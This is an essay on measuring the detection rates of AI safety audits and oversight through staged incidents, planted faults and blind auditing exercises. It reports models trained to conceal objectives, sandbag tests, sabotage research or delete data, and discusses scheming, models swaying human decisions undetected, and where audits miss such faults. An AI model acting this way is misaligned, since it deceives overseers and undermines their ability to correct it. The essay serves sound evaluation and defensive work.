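A developer can estimate what share of its incidents it detects by secretly staging some, as undercover testers do at airports. Suppose its security staff stage 50 harmless break-outs from its test environments, and the monitoring team reports 40 of them. The team then detects about 80% of such incidents (95% confidence interval roughly 66% to 90%), so if it has logged eight real incidents, about ten probably took place. If another developer's team caught only ten of 50 staged break-outs, four real incidents in its log would suggest that about 20 took place.

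An organisation can test an audit or a pre-release review similarly. It mixes deliberately unsafe models, which serve as positive controls, with clean ones, doesn't tell the reviewers which are which, and counts how many of each kind pass. The clean models are needed because a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise look perfect. The share of unsafe models that pass is the false pass rate, and comparing it with the share of clean models that pass gives the likelihood ratio of a pass.

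A few positive controls can't show that reviewers have a low false pass rate. If reviewers catch three out of three, the 95% upper limit on that rate is still 63%. They would have to catch 29 out of 29 to bring it down to 10%.

### Planted faults

Building a whole unsafe system is expensive, so software testers often plant individual faults in a real one. Ministry of Testing's *Defect seeding* describes this as a way of testing the test process itself. Suppose an organisation plants 20 faults, and reviewers who don't know where they are find 15 of them, along with 30 real faults. The reviewers found 75% of the planted faults. If they also found 75% of the real ones, then

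real faults in total = 30 / 0.75 = 40

and 10 real faults remain. With only 20 planted faults, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%, so between 3 and 29 real faults could remain.

The estimate also assumes that planted faults are as hard to find as real ones, which Ministry of Testing warns isn't always true. The table shows how much the estimate depends on this assumption.

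| Real faults compared with planted ones | Share of real faults found | Real faults in total | Real faults remaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equally easy to find | 75% | 40 | 10 |
| Three quarters as easy | 56% | 53 | 23 |
| Half as easy | 37.5% | 80 | 50 |

Planted faults are probably easier to find than real ones in most cases, because somebody had to think of them and the reviewers may do the same. According to teaching slides from Colorado State University, there is no such thing as an average fault, and the faults left after testing are the harder ones. A second review by the same people would therefore probably find less than 75% of the remaining faults. One remedy is to plant copies of real faults that earlier reviewers missed and somebody found later.

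An organisation that can't plant faults can compare the findings of two reviewers who work separately. Suppose one finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the faults the first one found, so a reasonable guess is that the second reviewer's 15 are half of all the faults, which makes 30 in total. Together they found 25, so an estimated five remain. This method underestimates the total when both reviewers miss the same hard faults.

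Planted errors can also test human oversight. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, point out that if reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, either the system is working well or the review is ceremonial. They recommend measuring how many planted errors reviewers catch, how long they spend on each case and how often they overrule the system. If reviewers approve 18 of 20 outputs that contain a serious planted error, their approval of other outputs is very weak evidence that those outputs are sound. The paper offers a perspective rather than new data, so it doesn't show how common ceremonial review is.

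### Blind auditing exercises

AI researchers now plant faults in whole models and ask auditors to find them. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then gave the model to four teams who didn't know the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it. One team missed it, which is a false pass rate of 25%, but with only four teams the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 81%.

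The teams also had different access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, while the team limited to the API didn't. An outside auditor who can only send prompts to a model therefore can't claim the 75% success rate.

One failed team is weak evidence that access made the difference, and larger studies have had mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its planted behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using only ordinary chat. The best additional tool, which had no access to the model's internal activity, raised this to 58%.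 Tools that read or altered that activity generally helped less.

In simulated audits by Goyal and colleagues, access mattered most for catching a developer who passed off a model's answer to one input as its answer to another. For estimating how differently a model treats two groups, more queries and computing power mattered more than access. The safest course is to measure auditors' false pass rate with the same access and the same kind of fault as in the real audit.

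The way researchers plant a behaviour also strongly affects how often an audit finds it. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51% of the time on the group of models that was easiest to audit and 22% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. A developer that built only the easiest kind would estimate a false pass rate of 49%, when the rate for the hardest kind was 78%. Nobody knows which kind most resembles a frontier model with a fault that arose by accident.

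Human auditors can take part in an exercise only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI auditors can repeat it as often as researchers like. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a report on Anthropic's work, describes an AI agent that found the hidden objective from the 2025 exercise in 13% of runs, and in 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many agents. The researchers had used the same exercise to develop the agent, so these figures may overstate its ability.

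### When auditors suspect clean models

The 2025 exercise couldn't measure false alarms because its only model had a planted fault. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included clean models. At the UK AI Security Institute, one team prepared two models that sandbagged, meaning they hid an ability during a test, and three that had odd but harmless habits meant to attract suspicion. A second team had 160 person-hours to tell the two kinds apart.

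The second team classified one of the five models correctly. It flagged one of the two sandbagging models and all three clean ones, so the only model it cleared was sandbagging. In a later phase, when the team could also train the models, it got two out of five right, while coin tosses would average 2.5. Taylor and colleagues rightly say that five models are too few to estimate a general detection rate, especially since the first team was trying to fool the second.

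The exercise still produced something useful. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. This was an unreliable way to detect sandbagging, because it sometimes improved the clean models too. But a developer that only wants to know what a model can do doesn't have to find out whether it was sandbagging. It can do the extra training before a test and use the higher score. (Models that sandbag for reasons of their own may be more stubborn than these ones, which researchers had trained to do it.)

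AI auditors raise false alarms too. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor read the answers of an ordinary Llama model with no planted goal. When the model's instructions forbade it to deny having a goal, the auditor correctly concluded that it had no hidden goal only 8% of the time. With two other sets of instructions, the auditor was right about half the time. If an auditor caught every faulty model but had a 92% false alarm rate, an alarm would raise the probability that a model was faulty from 50% to only 52%.

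The auditors also mustn't be able to find the answers. *CrossAudit* (2026) planned a sealed trial with planted defects, but an AI agent from a second company found that the seal had failed, partly because anyone could work out the answer key from a public program. The paper then downgraded its results to exploratory. An organisation that runs its own exercise should have an outsider check the seal before the auditors start.

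### Planted saboteurs and planted sabotage

Anthropic tested its own pre-release audit in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The team trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and added two clean ones. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a researcher who normally works on these audits was given two hours to reach a verdict and judged all five models correctly.

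The AI agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts of the other two, but averaging and summarizing thousands of transcripts obscured them. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts himself. A developer that skipped this manual step to save time would have wrongly passed two of the three saboteurs instead of none.

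*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, November 2026) reports a harder test. One researcher carried out ten AI safety experiments honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions with misleading conclusions. Twenty-five people audited the results with help from AI, spending up to 90 minutes on each. They fully identified a planted fault in 17% of the cases where they could have found one. The best AI auditor, Claude Fable 5.1, did so in 32%, though the gap could be due to chance.

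The auditors also estimated the probability that each experiment was sabotaged. In the table, an estimate of 54% or more counts as an alarm. The table compares the results with those of the other two exercises that included clean cases.

| Exercise | Faulty cases missed | Clean cases flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treutlein and colleagues, researcher with AI agent | 0 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Taylor and colleagues, before training was allowed | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
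| Shenoy and colleagues, human auditors | 49% | 31% |

At these rates, a pass from one of Shenoy's human auditors has a likelihood ratio of 0.71 (0.49 / 0.69), which lowers a 50% probability of sabotage only to 42%. The exercise had a single saboteur, who already knew the honest results, and the auditors had only 90 minutes to check a project that may have taken more than a week. They would probably have done better with more time or a less skilled saboteur.

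The rows probably differ so much because the effort put into hiding the faults varied. Treutlein's saboteurs did not try to avoid detection. A false pass rate therefore describes how a control performs against a particular kind of opponent, and an organisation that quotes one should say how well the planted faults were hidden.

It should also say what kind of fault it planted. Anthropic's audit had caught all three saboteurs by January 2026, but its audits gave no warning of the misconduct behind that year's hacking incidents. The models in those incidents weren't attempting sabotage, so the January exercise provided very little information about them. Anthropic's pre-release tests now include a misconfigured hacking exercise with no legitimate solution. This should catch the same fault if it returns, but may miss faults nobody has thought of.

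Finding one fault is also a poor reason to stop looking. One of Shenoy's sabotaged experiments had three major faults. Four of five auditors fully identified one of them, and the fifth partly identified it, but none found the other two.

### Attacking the argument

A control can catch every planted fault and still support a bad decision if the safety argument relies on it for something it doesn't do. Testing the argument takes people willing to attack it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tested Google DeepMind's published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro in this way in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

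Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developer didn't intend. DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which means understanding its own circumstances well enough to exploit them. DeepMind then used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. If the argument is sound, a model that lacks either one can't cause severe harm by scheming.

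Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that breaks a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence, and records every doubt that could change the conclusion. They first read the case separately, so that they wouldn't all follow the first person to speak. Then they worked out for themselves how the model could cause severe harm, checked each step of DeepMind's reasoning, and judged how strongly each test result supported the claim based on it.

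The reviewers' most damaging finding is that severe harm doesn't require stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers replied with the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty software update, with no concealment, crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. They also cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes through a software error, but that loss is well short of the $1 billion in their own definition of severe harm.

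The CrowdStrike outage alone refutes the premise as DeepMind stated it. It doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause such an outage on purpose, because a model would still need the access and the skill. DeepMind could repair the argument by showing that its staff check every change the model makes to important systems before the change takes effect, but that would be a different argument and would need its own evidence.

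The reviewers also found that nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness depended on whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task, so they counted the 11 as about three distinct tests. If each independent failure halved the odds that a model has situational awareness (an invented figure), 11 failures would cut the odds about 2,000-fold, but three would cut them only eightfold. The reviewers judged the results to be moderate evidence that the model doesn't reliably do what these tests measure, and weak evidence that it lacks situational awareness in general.

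They then wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that DeepMind's conclusion doesn't follow:

- The tests can't establish that the model lacks the abilities, partly because DeepMind hadn't ruled out sandbagging.
- DeepMind relies on human oversight but doesn't describe it in practical terms. Models can produce more work than people can review, and in one of DeepMind's own tests they swayed human decisions 35% to 56% of the time without being detected.
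- Testing the model isn't enough without evidence about the organisation, such as how it controls new versions, protects its test software and resists pressure to relax its checks.

The reviewers set out to show that the model was unsafe to deploy. This helps counter the bias of people defending their own work, but it also guarantees a long list of objections. No developer could currently answer some of them, such as the demand for proof that a model isn't sandbagging. The reviewers also held the case to the standard of a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or only published it as research. The length of their list is therefore a poor measure of how bad the case was. The false premise and the repetitive tests matter most, because they weaken the conclusion even by an ordinary standard.

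Most of the reviewers' recommendations would make a safety case easier to challenge. A developer should state which decision the case supports, which version of the model it covers, where the model will run, and what evidence would overturn the conclusion. The reviewers also want the organisation, rather than named employees, to be listed as the author, so that criticism doesn't feel personal. Outsiders should make their own list of risks before they read the developer's.

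### Reviewers who need permission

Barrett and colleagues worked almost entirely from public documents, so they could publish freely but couldn't see whatever DeepMind had left out. Reviewers with inside access usually have to accept conditions. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, according to Goyal and colleagues. The researchers could address seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Anthropic similarly had the right to veto METR's spring review.

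A veto does the most damage when the public doesn't know that a review took place. Suppose reviewers criticise 80% of unsound safety cases and 20% of sound ones, and the developer blocks every critical review. If the public knew that a review was under way and nothing appeared, it should raise its estimate of the probability that the case is unsound from 50% to 80%. If it didn't know about the review, it would have no reason to change its estimate. Announcing each review when it begins would take almost no effort and would remove much of the developer's benefit from blocking it.

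### Declared assumptions

A full review by outsiders takes months. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose something that a developer can do at once, which is to publish the assumptions behind its evaluations and justify each one. For an existing model, they identify three:

- The evaluators have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks can't do the dangerous task either.
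- The evaluators have brought out the model's full abilities.

Claims about future models need more assumptions, such as the assumption that warning signs will appear well before a dangerous ability does. Outside experts would review the justifications, and regulators could halt development if the justifications were inadequate.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, because evaluators can give themselves better tools and access than attackers have. They currently see no way to justify some of the assumptions for models that act on their own, which might find a route to harm that no human would consider. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, they add that tests can establish a lower limit on a model's abilities but not an upper one.

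The claim about upper limits is right if it means certain limits, but positive controls can provide a probable one. Suppose researchers hide an ability in 20 models, and testers recover it in 18 of them. If the same testers then fail to find that ability in a new model, the odds that the model has it fall by a factor of about ten, assuming testers never find an ability that isn't there. However, an ability in a real model might be harder to find than the planted ones, in which case the odds would fall by less.

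The halting rule is harder to defend. An unjustified assumption leaves a safety claim unsupported, but it isn't evidence that the model is dangerous. If nobody can justify the assumptions for autonomous models, a strict version of the rule would stop development of every high-risk system, including those with a low probability of causing harm. Someone who thinks the possible harm is catastrophic may accept that result, but they have to justify it by the size of the harm.

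A public list would be useful even without the halting rule. If Anthropic had listed its assumption that the hacking-test machines were offline, with a named person responsible for checking it before each test, somebody might have found the open connection in January instead of July. The list would also complement Kaur's template for reporting clean results, which covers a test's statistics but not whether the testers chose the right tasks.

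### Verdicts that someone can score

A verdict such as "very low risk" is hard to prove wrong because nobody has said how often a very low risk should come true. A developer can check a probability against what happens. If it rates each of 20 releases at a 1% chance of a serious incident, it should expect 0.2 incidents in total. The table compares the possible outcomes at a 1% risk with those at a true risk of 5%.

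| Releases with a serious incident, out of 20 | If the true risk is 1% each | If the true risk is 5% each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82% | 36% |
| One | 17% | 38% |
| Two or more | 1.7% | 26% |

If the ratings were right, two or more incidents would occur less than 2% of the time. After seeing that many, someone who had thought the two risk levels equally likely should be 94% confident that the true risk was 5%. A clean record is much less informative. After what might be several years of releases, it would lower that person's confidence that the risk was 5% only from 50% to 30%.

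The calculation assumes that incidents are independent. If one misconfigured test environment causes incidents with three models, those incidents are closer to one failure than to three. Anyone scoring a developer's record should therefore group incidents that share a cause, preferably using rules agreed in advance.

When disasters are rare, the worse forecaster can even get the better score. The Brier score, a common method, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. As long as no disaster occurs, someone who always says 0% will beat someone who says 1%, however dangerous the systems are. Developers should therefore also forecast events common enough to score, such as whether better tools will raise a model's score on a hacking test by more than 10 points. If a committee gives 50 such events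 a 20% chance each, about ten should happen. A bad record on these events is a strong reason to doubt the committee's judgment about disasters, though a good record doesn't prove that its judgment is sound.

Barnett and Thiergart noted in 2024 that evaluators had no track record of forecasting what future models could do. Blind exercises are a quick way to build a related record for auditors, because the organisers know the right answers. In Anthropic's exercise, the researcher estimated a more than 97% chance that each of the three saboteur models was trying to sabotage the company. For the two clean models, he said only that the chance was below 50%, because he had seen some warning signs. If he had reported only three failures and two passes, readers would not have known how much less certain he was about the passes.

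A numerical estimate can look more precise than it is. Barrett and colleagues considered publishing likelihood ratios for DeepMind's evidence but decided against it because the inputs were highly subjective and the tests overlapped. That is a good reason to give a wide range, such as 0.1% to 3%, and explain where it comes from. Unlike "very low", even a wide range is specific enough to be proved wrong.

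### Conditions that void a pass

A passing result applies only to the system as it was when tested, and organisations tend to forget this as the system changes, as happened with the 737 MAX. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers state in advance which changes to the model or its deployment would invalidate a safety case. They cite DeepMind's practice as a concern. When a model stays below an alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next regular test won't reach the critical level of ability that the threshold is meant to warn of. Yet DeepMind is trying to improve some of the abilities whose absence makes the model safe.

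An organisation could attach conditions like these to each pass:

| Change | Why the pass may no longer hold | Reasonable response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New model version | Testers examined a different model | Rerun the main tests and a sample of planted faults |
| New tools, memory or permissions | The system can now do things that nobody tested | Repeat the tests with the new tools |
| Saturated test | The score no longer separates safe models from unsafe ones | Replace the test, or assume the model has the ability |
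| A positive control passes | The test misses a fault it used to catch | Stop relying on the test until someone explains why |
| An incident that the safety case called unlikely | One of its assumptions may be false | Review every claim that depends on it |
| Expiry date | Attackers and users have changed their methods | Renew the pass or let it lapse |

Kasneci and Kasneci want organisations to set concrete failure thresholds at which they will halt a release or return to an earlier version. These thresholds are much easier to agree on before a launch than afterwards, when the people who approved it have a reason to explain a failure away.

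A developer can void a pass without withdrawing the system. If a chatbot is given access to email, its earlier tests of medical advice may still be informative, and only the claims about what it can do with email lose their support. Until the new tests are done, the developer can offer the feature to a few users or require a person to approve each message. If every minor update voided every pass, engineers would probably describe large changes as minor ones.

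Stricter standards also delay safe and useful work. Suppose 10 of 1,000 research projects contain sabotage, and auditors perform as they did in the study by Shenoy and colleagues. The table shows what happens if they raise an alarm at a lower level of suspicion.

| Suspicion needed for an alarm | Sabotaged projects caught, out of 10 | Honest projects flagged, out of 990 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 54% | 5 | 307 |
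| 30% | 8 | 723 |

The lower threshold catches about three more sabotaged projects and flags 416 more honest ones. It is worth using only if missing one sabotaged project is more than about 130 times as bad as delaying an honest one. That could easily be true if the sabotage would corrupt the safety tests of a frontier model. But the delayed projects in this example are safety research too, so delaying hundreds of them could leave models less safe than letting a few more bad results through.
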